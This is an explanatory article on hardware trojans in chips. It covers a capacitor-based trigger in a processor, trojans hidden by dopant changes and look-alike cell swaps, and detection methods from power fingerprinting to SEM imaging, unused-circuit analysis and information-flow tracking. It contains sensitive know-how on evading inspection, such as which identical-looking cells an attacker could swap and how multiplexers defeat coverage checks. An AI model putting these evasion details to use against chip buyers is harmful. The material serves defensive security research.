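The trigger contains a tiny capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. Each time a chosen wire in the processor changes value, a little charge moves onto the capacitor, and some of it leaks away between changes. Occasional changes therefore have no lasting effect, but if the wire changes many times in quick succession, the capacitor's voltage passes a threshold and the payload gives the running program full control of the processor.

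Digital test software represents a wire as 0 or 1, so it cannot represent a half-charged capacitor. MERO explicitly excludes analogue triggers for this reason. Other software can simulate charge, but running it on a whole processor for thousands of clock ticks is impractical. Yang and colleagues therefore had a real chip made, with their trojan added to empty space in the finished layout of the open-source OR1200 processor.

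The trigger measured 6.4 by 2 micrometres, about 0.0006% of the chip's area of 2.1 square millimetres. A digital version would have needed 91 cells and about 30 times the area. Yang and colleagues say the attack needs as little as one extra gate. *T-TER* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) counts two added cells, one for the capacitor and one for the logic gate that delivers the payload.

The attack worked on all ten chips that Yang and colleagues tested, at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C. On average, the trigger needed about 7 to 14 changes in the wire's signal, depending on the trigger's design and how fast the signal changed. The researchers chose a wire whose signal changes when a program divides by zero, since ordinary programs seldom do this repeatedly. They ran five benchmark programs at the same six temperatures, and none activated the trojan.

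Running five ordinary programs tests a chip less thoroughly than a determined tester would. Someone who happened to divide by zero in a tight loop would activate this trojan almost at once, whereas the 64-bit pattern would take thousands of years to find by chance. The tester would still have to notice the result, and Yang and colleagues point out that most programs run identically with or without extra privileges. They also built a two-stage version that requires two different wires to change rapidly, which makes accidental activation less likely.

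The trojan had little effect on the chip's physical behaviour. In simulation, the trigger used at most half a microwatt, compared with 16 to 24 milliwatts for the whole processor running ordinary programs. It delayed the signal on the chosen wire by 1.2 picoseconds, or 0.03% of a clock cycle.

The study is strong evidence that the circuit works in silicon, but weaker evidence that a foundry employee could have inserted it. The researchers had the processor's full design and knew which wires to use. An attacker with only the layout would first have to reconstruct the netlist and work out what its unnamed parts did. Yang and colleagues think this is feasible, and they identified the privilege bit in a netlist without meaningful names.

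### Detecting or blocking A2

Yang and colleagues concluded that testing before use was unlikely to expose the trojan, and recommended using trusted circuits to monitor the processor while it runs. *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2018) proposed putting a detector on the chip. One processor protected this way monitors chosen signals and interrupts the running program if any of them changes abnormally often. The monitor detects the rapid switching that charges the capacitor, so it doesn't need to recognise the payload. But the designer has to guess which signals an attacker would use, and Dubrova and colleagues warn that a foundry can disable detection circuitry when it makes the chip.

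Other researchers have tried to leave no empty space on the chip where an attacker could add a trojan. Cells typically fill only 60% to 80% of the available space in a layout, because the wires need room. The designer could fill the gaps with cells whose removal a test would reveal. Trippel and colleagues consider it infeasible to fill every gap, and the A2 trojan needs only a very small one.

Trippel and colleagues propose surrounding each security-critical wire with guard wires, so that an attacker can't connect anything to it without cutting or moving a guard. After manufacture, an inspector can send an electrical pulse along a guard wire and measure the reflections, which change if someone has altered the wire's length or shape. They report an overhead of about 1%, and their analysis of protected layouts found that the method blocked the A2 trojan.

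To use guard wires, the designer has to identify every critical wire in advance. The method also covers only trojans that add circuitry, because Trippel and colleagues knew of no stealthy, controllable trojan that worked by replacing existing parts. Guard wires offer no obvious protection against the more recent cell swap by Dorschel and colleagues, which needs no new wire to a critical signal.

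## Measuring and imaging the finished chip

An untriggered trojan still leaves physical traces. Its gates draw a little power, and they slow down any wire the attacker connected them to. An inspector can look for a trojan by measuring these side channels, without knowing its trigger. An inspector can also take the chip apart and compare microscope images of it with its layout. Both methods need a golden reference, so they mainly help against trojans inserted during fabrication.

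### Fingerprinting a batch of chips

*Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (2007), by Agrawal and colleagues, borrowed a technique from codebreaking. Attackers can sometimes work out a smart card's secret key by recording how its power use changes while it encrypts data. A similar recording can suggest that a chip contains unauthorized circuitry.

The inspector picks a few chips from a batch, runs the same inputs on each, and records their power use, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. Taking these chips apart to confirm that they are clean destroys them, so the inspector measures them first. The measurements provide a fingerprint, a statistical description of the signal that clean chips produce and how much it normally varies. The inspector then only has to run the same inputs on the rest of the batch and reject any chip whose signal fits the fingerprint badly.

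Each measurement has four parts:

measured signal = expected signal + process variation + measurement noise + trojan's contribution

Running the inputs many times and averaging the results removes most of the measurement noise. Averaging doesn't remove process variation, because it is a fixed property of each chip. Agrawal and colleagues therefore used a statistical method that breaks the differences among clean chips into separate patterns over time. Clean chips may differ a lot along some of these patterns and hardly at all along others, so even a small trojan can stand out if it affects a pattern that barely varies among clean chips.

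The method detected trojans between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth the size of the main circuit. The smaller of the two trojans that King and colleagues put in a processor, at about 1 part in 1,900, is within this range. The A2 trigger is probably below it, since it used at most about 1 part in 32,000 of the processor's power.

These results came from power simulations of a few representative circuits, not from measurements of real chips. Agrawal and colleagues also warned that finding smaller trojans in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require engineers to design the chips differently. A ten-thousandth of a chip with 100 million transistors is 10,000 transistors, enough for about 2,500 simple gates, whereas King and colleagues needed only 1,341 gates for their hidden processor mode.

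### How normal variation hides a small trojan

Suppose that clean chips of one design use 100 milliwatts on average, with a standard deviation of 5 milliwatts, and that a trojan adds 0.1 milliwatts. An inspector who rejects every chip that uses more than 110 milliwatts will reject about 23 of every 1,000 clean chips and about 24 of every 1,000 chips with the trojan, which is hardly better than rejecting chips at random.

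A more accurate power meter wouldn't help, because the 5% is a real difference between the chips. The inspector could compare the averages of two large groups instead, but would need about 20,000 chips in each for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. The inspector would have to destroy all 20,000 chips in one group to be sure that group was clean.

*Quantification of Power Based Hardware Trojan Detection* calls process variation the "main enemy" of the method and examines the effect of dividing the circuit into a grid. If the chip in the example had 100 regions that each used 1 milliwatt, the same trojan would add 10% to its region's power. With 5% variation in each region, that is two standard deviations instead of a fiftieth of one. But the inspector now makes 100 comparisons per chip, and at the same threshold about two regions of every clean chip would raise a false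 alarm. Comparing each region with its neighbours reduces the false alarms, since nearby parts of a chip tend to vary together.

An attacker can also make the trojan harder to detect by cutting its power while it is dormant. Jin and Sullivan, in *Real-Time Trust Evaluation in Integrated Circuits*, designed a trojan that does this with power gating, a common way to shut off idle circuitry, and showed that it could escape advanced fingerprinting in that state.

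Fingerprinting also depends on the inspector's ability to recognise a clean chip. If the foundry altered the whole batch and the inspector overlooked the change when taking the first few chips apart, the fingerprint would include the trojan's power use and every altered chip would pass.

### Taking a chip apart

Asadi (2021), in *IC Reverse Engineering*, divides reverse engineering into five steps. The inspector removes the package, often with hot sulphuric or nitric acid, then strips the chip's layers, photographs them, identifies the structures in the images and reconstructs the netlist. An inspector who already has the layout can skip the last step and compare the images with the layout.

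Visible light has too long a wavelength to show the smallest structures on a modern chip, so inspectors use a scanning electron microscope (SEM), which moves a beam of electrons across the surface and measures the electrons that come off it. *Circuit Tracing on Integrated Circuit Using FIB Passive Voltage Contrast Effect* (Krechmer, Sorkin and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual routine. The operator removes one layer while keeping the surface flat, takes many small images, stitches them together, and uses image recognition to turn the result into layout data, then repeats the process for the next layer. At 10 nanometres per pixel, an image of a single layer of the small processor that contained the A2 trojan would take 21 billion pixels.

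The inspector can instead grind away the silicon from the back of the chip, which exposes the transistors first. This takes far less work, and one set of images shows which standard cell sits in each position, but not how the wires in the upper layers connect the cells. A2 should still be easier to find this way than by measuring power, because the attacker added its cells where the layout is empty.

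Less destructive methods exist, but they show less or cost more. Dorschel and colleagues note that X-ray imaging has so far needed a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, to show enough detail. Infrared light is much cheaper and passes through silicon. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, introduced a way to use it on chips that are already installed in a finished product, with the aim of making inspection affordable for ordinary users. (A US government imaging programme was also called IRIS, but it is unrelated.)

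Huang's method can't show individual transistors in a modern chip, but it can rule out some large changes. In his blog post *Name that Ware, January 2023* (bunniestudios, 2023), he expects it to reveal an added block of memory or extra circuits for sending signals off the chip. It would probably also show that someone had regenerated a block of logic from its source code, since the cells would end up in different places. A swap of one cell for another of the same size is much too small for it to detect.

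### How many chips an inspector has to destroy

Because an SEM inspection usually ruins the chip, a buyer can apply it only to a sample. If a fraction *f* of a large batch contains a trojan and the inspector picks *n* chips at random, the chance that all of them are clean is

(1 − f)^n

For a 95% chance of picking at least one altered chip, the chance of picking none must be no more than 0.05. This requires a sample of roughly 3 divided by *f* chips, where *f* is the fraction of chips that are altered.

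| Share of chips altered | Chips to destroy for a 95% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

If a buyer destroys 299 chips to inspect them and finds nothing, it is unlikely that 1% or more of the chips in the batch were altered. This doesn't mean the batch is 95% likely to be clean. If an attacker altered 1,000 chips in a batch of a million, a sample of 299 would miss all of them 74% of the time.

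The formula also assumes that inspectors never overlook a trojan in a chip they examine. If they recognise it only half the time, they need to examine 598 chips instead of 299. If the trojan looks exactly like the intended circuit, no number of samples is enough.

Fingerprinting and imaging partly make up for each other's weaknesses. A trojan in every chip will be in the first one the inspector takes apart for imaging, while fingerprinting may find a trojan that is in only a few, because it can test every chip. To escape both, an attacker has to make a change that hardly affects the chip's power use and that the inspector can't see in an image.

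### Changing the silicon without changing its shape

Becker and colleagues attempted such a change with the trojan they designed for Intel's random-number generator. Doping makes silicon either n-type, with extra mobile electrons, or p-type, with a shortage of them. Each region of a transistor needs a particular type, and using the wrong one in parts of a logic gate can fix the gate's output at 0 or 1 without changing its outline, contacts or wires.

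Becker and colleagues argued that optical inspection and several other common checks would therefore miss such a change. They also altered part of an encryption circuit designed to resist power analysis, and showed that the alteration made the circuit open to attack again.

A year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014) that the doping was visible after all. They used passive voltage contrast, a technique engineers already relied on to find out why chips had failed. As the microscope's beam scans the metal contacts above the transistors, it leaves some charge on them. How easily that charge drains away depends on the doping of the silicon underneath, so the contacts end up at different voltages and some look brighter than others. Zonenberg (2025) explains how to use the same effect to read memory bits that look identical in ordinary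 SEM images.

Sugawara and colleagues tested a purpose-made chip whose designers had used doping to hide a circuit's function from competitors. This technique works on the same principle as the trojan, so the experiment is good evidence against the claim that such changes are invisible. It doesn't measure how often an inspector would find a few altered transistors among millions in an unfamiliar processor. *Plasma FIB Deprocessing of Integrated Circuits from the Backside* reports visible doping contrast on a commercial Opteron processor, over an area of about 0.8 by 0.8 millimetres.

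Covering an entire chip is harder. The contrast depends on the condition of the surface, and air contaminates a sample as it moves from the machine that strips the layers to the microscope. *High-Quality Passive Voltage Contrast Imaging* (2026) presents a system that combines the two machines. *He-ion Beam Imaging for Accurate Hardware Trojan Detection* notes that heavily doped silicon can be hard to tell from filler cells, which occupy gaps in a layout and do nothing, in ordinary SEM images. An attacker could replace one with the other, so the researchers tried using a beam of helium ions to tell them apart.

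### Cells that look the same and do different things

An attacker may not need unusual doping if the foundry's library contains two cells that look alike but compute different things. Dorschel and colleagues searched for such pairs in a public collection of images that Puschner, Moos and colleagues released with a 2023 study. The collection contains SEM images of the backs of four digital chips, together with their layouts. The chips come from four manufacturing generations with progressively smaller transistors, known as 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (nm).

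Puschner and colleagues set up a contest in which one team introduced differences between the chips and their layouts and another tried to find them. The second team found all the swapped standard cells on the three older chips but missed three of six on the 28 nm chip, whose images were also the noisiest. It wasn't clear whether the team would have found those three with a better microscope or whether the cells were too similar to tell apart.

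To separate the two explanations, Dorschel and colleagues reduced each cell to the positions of its vias. These are the small vertical connections between the transistors and the wiring, and they show up as bright dots. They took 50 examples of each cell type, lined them up, and kept only the dots that appeared in most of them. This removed most of the random noise, which rarely appears in the same place twice. They checked the results by eye and had to correct fewer than 10% of them.

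The next step was to compare every two cells that had the same width and different functions, since a cell of another width wouldn't fit in the gap. The similarity score is

similarity = matching vias / all vias in the two cells

When one cell is laid over the other, two vias match if they are less than half the generation's minimum spacing apart. In one example, 12 of 16 vias match, for a score of 0.75. A score of 1 means the two patterns are the same.

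| Chip | Average score | Pairs that score 1 | Most similar pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0.35 | 1 | XOR and XNOR |
| 65 nm | 0.37 | 0 | XOR and XNOR (0.97) |
| 40 nm | 0.37 | 1 | Constant 1 and constant 0 |
| 28 nm | 0.50 | 5 | Inverter and buffer |

Most pairs of cells are easy to tell apart. The exceptions are mainly cells with opposite outputs, which the paper calls "invisible inversions". Four of the five pairs that look identical at 28 nm consist of an inverter, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, and a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged. The fifth consists of an XOR, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR, which outputs 1 when they are the same. These cells are common, and the 28 nm chip contains 5,379 copies of that XOR alone, so an attacker would have many places to choose from.

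Even after averaging removed most of the noise, the 28 nm cells looked more alike than the others. This is strong evidence that better images alone wouldn't solve the problem for this library. Dorschel and colleagues expect it to get worse as transistors shrink further, because tighter packing forces cells into a more regular structure. The evidence for a general trend is much weaker, since they had only one library from each generation. The scores also don't rise steadily, as the 65 nm library has more highly similar pairs than the 40 nm one and the large increase comes only at 28 nm.

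### Finding every planted swap, and missing others

Dorschel and colleagues also turned their measure into a detector, which flags a cell if its vias fit another type better than the one the layout specifies. On the cell swaps from the 2023 contest, six per chip, it compared with the original method as follows:

| Chip | Missed in 2023 | Missed by the new detector | False alarms in 2023 | False alarms with the new detector |
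|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0 | 0 | 136 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 0 | 0 | 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 0 | 0 | 11 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 | 0 | 343 | 91 |

The new detector found every swap. The paper's introduction claims fewer false alarms on three of the four chips, but the results show this for only two. On the 65 nm chip, the software mistook bright flaws in the images for vias, so an inspector would have to check thousands of harmless cells by hand. The older method compares whole images and handles such flaws better, so the researchers recommend using both.

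The first team in the contest hadn't deliberately picked the most similar pairs of cells, so a perfect score on its swaps is weak evidence that the detector would catch an attacker who knows which cells look alike. Dorschel and colleagues therefore ran a second test. For each of the ten most similar pairs in a library, they treated every copy of one cell as if it had replaced the other and counted how many the detector missed. On the 28 nm chip, the detector did very badly on the five identical pairs and much better from the sixth pair onwards. On the 90 nm chip, it missed almost none except in the one identical pair. On the 65 nm chip, it missed about half of the swaps for two of the ten pairs.

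Their trojan for the Ibex processor core makes the privilege check always allow access. The 28 nm version needed only two such swaps, between inverters and buffers, and the 65 nm version needed three, between XOR and XNOR. No wires had to move, because the connections of the old and new cells line up exactly.

The researchers didn't have either version made. They simulated the finished layouts and used the existing images to judge what an inspector would see. The case is stronger at 28 nm than at 65 nm because identical pairs exist only at 28 nm. If the detector had an independent 50% chance of missing each of the three 65 nm swaps, it would miss all three only one time in eight.

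This trojan has no trigger, so any test that attempts a forbidden operation will expose it. Dorschel and colleagues say that a version with a trigger would need significantly more swaps and a more sophisticated design. They showed that a useful change can escape this type of imaging, but not that the same change can escape a competent functional test.

The researchers use "indistinguishable" only for these images, taken from the back of the chip at this quality, and some pairs with a score of 1 do differ slightly in features other than their vias. Imaging that shows doping could separate some of these pairs, although the researchers expect it to be expensive and difficult to do evenly across a whole chip. Exposing the lowest layer of wiring from the front would help with certain pairs, but probably not with the XOR and XNOR at 90 nm, whose contacts are in the same places. The researchers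 didn't test whether power measurements would reveal the swaps, and they didn't consider attackers who change the manufacturing process.

### Leaving out the look-alikes

The problem is easy to fix while a chip is still being designed. Dorschel and colleagues told the design software not to use the nine cell types that make up the five identical pairs at 28 nm. Each type came in eight variants, so this took 72 instructions. The software built the same functions from other cells, with overheads of 0.013% in area, 0.047% in timing and 0.022% in power.

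An attacker can still take the excluded cells from the foundry's library. But the design no longer contains the cells they resemble, so inserting one would visibly change the pattern of vias. Pairs of cells that are merely similar remain, and excluding those too would restrict the designer more.

A designer has to do this check only once per library. A laptop took about 20 hours to locate the vias in the 28 nm images, and a person took two to four hours to review the results. A designer who has the library's own drawings can use them instead of chip images. Dorschel and colleagues also want library makers to give every cell a different via pattern, which would be one of several ways to harden a layout in advance.

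The remedy doesn't help anyone who has already bought a chip with look-alike cells. The paper ranks destructive imaging behind cheaper precautions, such as protecting the layout file on its way to the foundry, controlling who can open it and recording every change. A design house can take these precautions, but its customers can't check whether it did.

### The case for publishing layouts

A customer who wants to inspect a chip independently needs a layout to compare it with, and manufacturers seldom release one. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in November 2026 that they should. CoinGape covered his article, "A Shallow Dive into Open-source Chip Design", in *Vitalik Warns Hardware Security Cannot Be Verified Without Open-Source Physical Chip Designs*.

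Some manufacturers publish the source code of their chips in a language such as Verilog. According to CoinGape, Buterin argues that this lets other engineers build a chip with the same function but doesn't help them check an existing one. The same code can produce many different arrangements of cells and wires, so an auditor needs the GDS layout files.

Buterin was concerned about hardware wallets, which attackers had already fitted with implants. He expects later attackers to replace the whole chip with one that looks and works almost the same. Few owners could detect this themselves, so he expects specialist auditors, journalists and civil-society groups to do most inspections. He mentions Huang's infrared method as one option. For subtler changes, auditors may need an electron microscope combined with an ion beam that cuts into the chip, which is expensive and sometimes destructive, according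 to Мінфін's *Чипи можуть красти криптовалюту непомітно* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same article.

One obstacle is that advanced foundries keep their design kits secret, including the drawings of their standard cells, which a complete layout would reveal. The open alternatives use older technology. Buterin lists processes from GlobalFoundries, SkyWater and the German institute IHP, the last two at 130 nm, and considers about 25 nm a realistic long-term goal. Chips of that kind could run a wallet but not the most demanding AI software. SkyWater describes its open kit as an experimental preview, not yet meant for production.

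Publication would also let anyone calculate the similarity scores for look-alike cells from an open library and see whether a chip's designers had avoided the dangerous pairs. This would matter at 25 nm, which is close to the generation in which Dorschel and colleagues found the most such pairs. A published layout could also help an attacker plan a change, but a foundry employee may already have access to the file, so secrecy gives little protection against the people with the best opportunity to use the layout in this way.

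Huang raises a more basic objection to relying on open designs. In bunniestudios' *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, he recalls editing chip masks himself and calls chips "surprisingly malleable" even after the design has gone to the factory. An open layout gives inspectors something to compare the chip with, but it doesn't prevent such edits. Inspectors still have to buy samples, destroy some of them, and use a method that can detect the change.

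## Trojans inserted by the designer, when no clean reference exists

A published layout helps an inspector only if the layout itself is clean. When the designer inserts a trojan, the layout and every chip contain it, so comparing the chips with the layout or with one another won't reveal it. The inspector has to search the design for circuitry that shouldn't be there, without a clean copy to compare it with.

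### Employees, vendors and design software

A rogue employee may need to change only one source file, as King and colleagues showed with their altered processors. In *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base*, Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues (2010) assume that one or a few designers are dishonest and that a separate group of engineers honestly tests the finished design. In that case, the company can at least look up who changed which file and ask colleagues what each part is for.

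The buyer of a licensed block usually has no clean version to compare it with. Gaikwad, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *Third-Party Hardware IP Assurance against Trojans through Supervised Learning and Post-processing*, point out that the buyer receives only a high-level specification from the vendor who may have planted the trojan. The buyer also has only the vendor's block from which to measure normal power use and signal delay. Since the buyer doesn't know how large the block should be, the vendor can hide a larger trojan with a more complicated trigger than a foundry could.

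Extra circuitry in a licensed block may also have an innocent explanation. DARPA's *Trust in Integrated Circuits* (2008), a paper by the US Defense Department's research agency on its TRUST program, notes that many blocks contain "unused" functions. A vendor who sells one block to many customers has good reason to include features that some of them don't need.

Design software could also insert a trojan. DARPA describes these programs as secret, millions of lines long and constantly changing, and says that some have to "call home" to their makers to work fully. But in this case engineers have something to compare. They can run the same design through another vendor's software, or check mathematically that the netlist computes the same function as the RTL. Either method could expose gates that the software added, but not a trojan that was already in the RTL.

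### The "if and only if" problem

DARPA called the difficulty of checking a design for additions "if and only if". Ordinary verification covers the "if" half by checking that the design performs every function in the specification. A buyer who fears a trojan also needs the "only if" half, which is that the design performs no other functions. According to DARPA, commercial design tools concentrated on the first half and generally didn't check for additional functions.

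A trojan inserted by the designer may break a stated rule on an input that nobody tests, such as a 64-bit pattern that overrides a processor's privilege check. An engineer could in principle rule this out by proving that the rule holds for every input. A trojan may also do something that the specification doesn't mention, such as sending data through an output that is normally idle. This breaks no written rule, so the engineer has nothing to prove until someone thinks of the rule and writes it down.

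Researchers have therefore looked for features that a trojan is likely to have whatever its purpose. The most obvious is that its circuitry does almost nothing until the trigger arrives.

### Circuits that made no difference during testing

One simple approach is to flag any line of the design's source code that the tests never run. Hicks and colleagues show how an attacker can defeat this check with three multiplexers, switches that pass on one of two inputs depending on a control signal. The first two switches produce X and Y by each choosing between a good value and an attack value, and the third outputs either X or Y.

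| Control signals | X | Y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Good | Good | Good |
| 0, 1 | Good | Attack | Good |
| 1, 0 | Attack | Good | Good |
| 1, 1 | Attack | Attack | Attack |

Tests that cover only the first three rows put every switch in both positions and run every line of code, but the output is always good because the attack uses only the fourth row.

Unused-circuit identification looks for logic that never changed the data passing through it during testing. Software lists every pair of signals in which data can flow from one to the other. It then runs the design's normal tests and removes a pair from the list as soon as its two signals differ, allowing for any delay between them. If a pair remains after all the tests, a plain wire could have replaced everything between the two signals without changing any test result.

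In the example, the first row eliminates the three pairs that start with the attack value. The second row eliminates Good–Y and Y–Output, and the third eliminates Good–X and X–Output. Only Good–Output remains, so the software flags the switches between the good value and the output, which are the trojan.

Hicks, King and colleagues tried this on the main pipeline of Leon3, the processor that King and others had altered two years earlier. They planted three trojans and ran three sets of tests in turn: those supplied with the processor, the official certification tests for its instruction set, and five they wrote to fill gaps. The table shows how many suspicious pairs remained after each set.

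| Trojan | Before testing | Supplied tests | Certification tests added | Five extra tests added | Pairs that belonged to the trojan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a program full privileges | 3,046 | 103 | 87 | 39 | 1 |
| Redirects memory access | 3,098 | 110 | 94 | 46 | 8 |
| Starts a hidden processor mode | 3,051 | 103 | 87 | 39 | 1 |

The method found all three trojans, with 38 false alarms each time. These false alarms came from legitimate circuits that the tests hadn't exercised, so better tests would produce fewer of them.

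The researchers' system, BlueChip, automatically removes every circuit flagged as suspicious, so nobody had to examine the 38 by hand. It replaces each one with a wire and adds a check that interrupts the processor whenever the removed circuit would have behaved differently from the wire. Software then carries out the interrupted instruction by another route. A false alarm therefore slows the processor slightly instead of breaking it. On average, the extra software work slowed programs by 0.3%, and the hardware changes slowed them by about 1.4%.

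BlueChip blocked all three attacks, but the computer could continue running normally after only two. After the attempt to redirect memory, the processor kept interrupting itself, so the attacker could still have stopped the machine from working.

The method assumes the trojan doesn't affect any output the tests check. A dishonest tester could undermine this assumption by adding a test that treats the trojan's output as correct. Hicks and colleagues consider that risk manageable because someone else can compare the test results with the published instruction set. The same team created the three trojans and the detector, so the perfect result shows mainly that the method works on the kind of trojan it was designed for.

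### Inputs that almost never matter

In 2013, Adam Waksman and colleagues at Columbia University introduced FANCI, short for Functional Analysis for Nearly-Unused Circuit Identification. It doesn't depend on anyone's tests. Instead, it estimates how much influence each wire in a circuit has on the wires it feeds, using a number called the control value:

control value = input combinations where flipping the wire changes the output / all input combinations

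In an AND gate with three inputs, flipping one input changes the output only when the other two are both 1. That is one of their four combinations, so the input's control value is 0.25. In an XOR gate, flipping an input always changes the output, so the control value is 1. In the circuit that recognises a 64-bit trigger, flipping one bit changes the output only when the other 63 already match the trigger, so the control value is about 1 in 9 quintillion.

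Trying every combination would take as long as finding the trigger by brute force, so FANCI tries a fixed number of them. The trigger wires will almost certainly have no effect in any of the sampled combinations. An ordinary test would miss the trojan for this reason, but FANCI uses the lack of effect to detect it. FANCI combines the control values of all the inputs that feed a wire, for example by averaging them, and flags wires with unusually low scores.

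FANCI's developers first tested it on 18 designs from Trust-Hub, the shared collection of planted trojans that Shakya and colleagues created. It flagged at least one wire in every trojan. The false-alarm rate was about 8% on the smallest design and below 1% on the others. At a rate of 1%, an engineer would have to examine 700 gates in a design of 70,000. A legitimate circuit that recognises one particular 64-bit address would score as low as the trigger does.

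In *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods*, Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues describe a harder trial, a 2013 competition in which research groups from several continents built their own designs with hidden backdoors meant to get past FANCI. The Columbia team had about three days to process the entries and spent roughly an hour examining the results for each by hand. They caught every stealthy backdoor, including one with a 66-bit trigger, but only a few of those that were often active. FANCI ignores frequently active circuits by design, because its developers expect ordinary testing to catch them.

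This is better evidence than the benchmark results, because the attackers knew which method they had to beat and could choose their own designs. But each entry contained exactly one backdoor, so the defenders always knew there was something to find. An engineer who receives a real block doesn't know whether it contains a backdoor, and has to decide when to stop investigating wires that look odd but may be harmless. Waksman and colleagues report that some of the larger designs would have taken more than three days to process, so they only partly analysed them.

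Both methods assume that a trojan's circuitry has almost no effect until it is triggered. Researchers later built trojans that fit this description too loosely to be detected. Gaikwad and colleagues see this as a general weakness of detectors that rely on one or two features. They propose training a machine-learning program on many features of the suspect block itself.

Their software inserts many known trojans into the block, labels their wires as malicious and labels all the original wires as innocent. If the vendor planted a trojan, its wires get the wrong label, but the correctly labelled trojan wires far outnumber them. A further step groups the suspicious wires into possible circuits, which reduced false alarms by up to 93% in their tests. The software no longer needs a trusted design to learn from, but it still depends on the vendor's trojan resembling the ones it inserted.

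### Following a secret through the gates

Another approach tracks the data the owner wants to protect instead of looking for the trojan itself. An engineer labels important data, such as an encryption key, and software works out which wires the data can influence. If the label can reach an output where the key doesn't belong, the design has a leak. *Theoretical Fundamentals of Gate Level Information Flow Tracking*, by Hu, Oberg and colleagues, sets out the theory for doing this one bit and one gate at a time.

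An AND gate with one secret input and one public input leaks the secret only when the public input is 1. The output then equals the secret, so it is labelled secret. When the public input is 0, the output is 0 whatever the secret is. A cruder rule that labelled the output secret whenever any input was secret would raise an alarm in both cases.

Tracking each gate separately can still produce false alarms. Suppose an AND gate combines a secret bit with its opposite. One of the two is always 0, so the output is always 0 and reveals nothing. But both inputs carry the label, and the rule for a single gate doesn't account for their always being different. The software would report a leak unless it analysed the gates together, which takes more computation.

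Suppose an encryption chip normally outputs encrypted data, but a trojan switches the output to the key when a particular 64-bit pattern arrives. A mathematical solver can find the pattern by working backwards from the output instead of trying inputs at random. The key reaches the output only if the switch is on, and the switch is on only if each of the 64 bits has a particular value. This method can work however rare the pattern is, although the solver may run out of time on a large or complicated circuit.

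Hu, Mao and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to licensed blocks in *Detecting Hardware Trojans with Gate-Level Information-Flow Tracking*. They report that the method can prove that a trojan exists without activating it, and that on Trust-Hub designs it revealed both trojans and accidental weaknesses that functional testing couldn't pinpoint. An abstract archived by CPS-VO, an online community for cyber-physical systems research, describes an information-flow model that located the trojan in one of Trust-Hub's encryption circuits.

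UC San Diego's *Researchers Devise Proactive Method for Detecting Hardware Trojans at the Gate-Level*, an announcement of the 2016 paper, claims that the method also determines whether a trojan caused the violation. But the method can identify only the gates responsible, not the intent behind them. This may not matter much to the owner, since an accidental leak of the key also needs fixing. Two of the researchers had founded a company in this field, Tortuga Logic, so they had a commercial interest in the method's success.

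The same approach can protect data from tampering. For the processor with the altered privilege check, an engineer could label all data a program supplies as untrusted and require that this data never affect the program's privileges, except through the proper instructions. The 64-bit trigger would break this rule. *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow* (2018) lists related methods, including proof-carrying code, in which a vendor supplies a proof of certain security properties for the buyer to check, and commercial software that looks for leaks.

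These methods assume little about the trigger, but they rely on the engineer to identify the sensitive data and every place it may legitimately go. Encrypted data depends on the key, so a rule that the key must never affect any output would reject every working encryption chip. The engineer has to make an exception for properly encrypted data, and a trojan that weakened the encryption might fit within that exception. A proof about how data moves through the wires also doesn't cover a key that leaks through power use, as in the chip that Perez and Pagliarini altered, or a trojan that shuts the chip down.

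### A planted trojan found in conversation

These tools take expertise to use. *VeriChat* (Saha, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant meant to make them easier to use, which answers questions about chip security and runs open-source verification software on a design the user uploads. The assistant uses large language models to choose the steps, write the tests and explain the results, and draws on a library of 28,221 papers and articles.

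As a demonstration, the researchers planted a trojan in an S-box, the part of AES encryption that replaces each byte with another. After three particular bytes arrived in order, the trojan leaked a secret key through a status light, one bit at a time over eight clock ticks. A random sequence of three bytes has about a 1 in 17 million chance of triggering it.

VeriChat first confirmed that the code had no syntax errors. It then converted the code to gates and found seven flip-flops (one-bit storage elements) that a plain S-box wouldn't need. Next it simulated the block with random inputs, a near miss and the exact trigger, and the key appeared at the status light. Finally, it ran a formal check, in which software searches all possible inputs over a limited number of clock ticks for a violation of a stated rule. VeriChat's first two sets of rules were too broad, so it used the error reports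 to revise them. On the third attempt, it isolated the rule that the light must stay off after the trigger, and the software reported a violation.

The main limit of this demonstration, according to Help Net Security's *A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors*, is that the same team designed, planted and found the trojan. The example was also unusually easy. The trigger bytes were in the source code, so VeriChat could use them in its simulation without having to search for them. One of the extra flip-flops was also named "trojan_armed", a clue that a real attacker would avoid leaving.

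The formal check is limited evidence. Its rule describes what should happen after the known trigger, so it confirmed what VeriChat had already flagged. The software also reported the violation at step 1, although the trigger takes three bytes to arrive. This suggests that the check began from a state the block wouldn't be in after a normal start, in which case the violation may not be the actual attack.

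The demonstration involved one small block and gives no false-alarm rate. In a separate 40-question test, a human expert judged 87.73% of VeriChat's factual claims to be correct, far more than for the other systems tested. As Help Net Security points out, about one claim in eight was still wrong, so an engineer would have to check its answers. Saha and colleagues have shown that a language model can connect existing tools into a useful sequence, but not that it can find a trojan whose author tried to hide it from those tools.

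### What a complete specification would settle

A complete specification would state the required value of every output at each clock tick, for every input and internal state. An engineer could then try to prove that the design matches it. If the proof succeeded, no trojan in the design could change a digital output, however rare its trigger and whoever wrote the code. The proof wouldn't cover power use, early wear or changes that a foundry made later.

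For an S-box, the AES standard gives the correct result for each of the 256 possible input bytes, so an engineer can require the block to produce that result and keep every other output constant. VeriChat's planted trojan would break this rule, which the engineer could write without knowing anything about the trigger.

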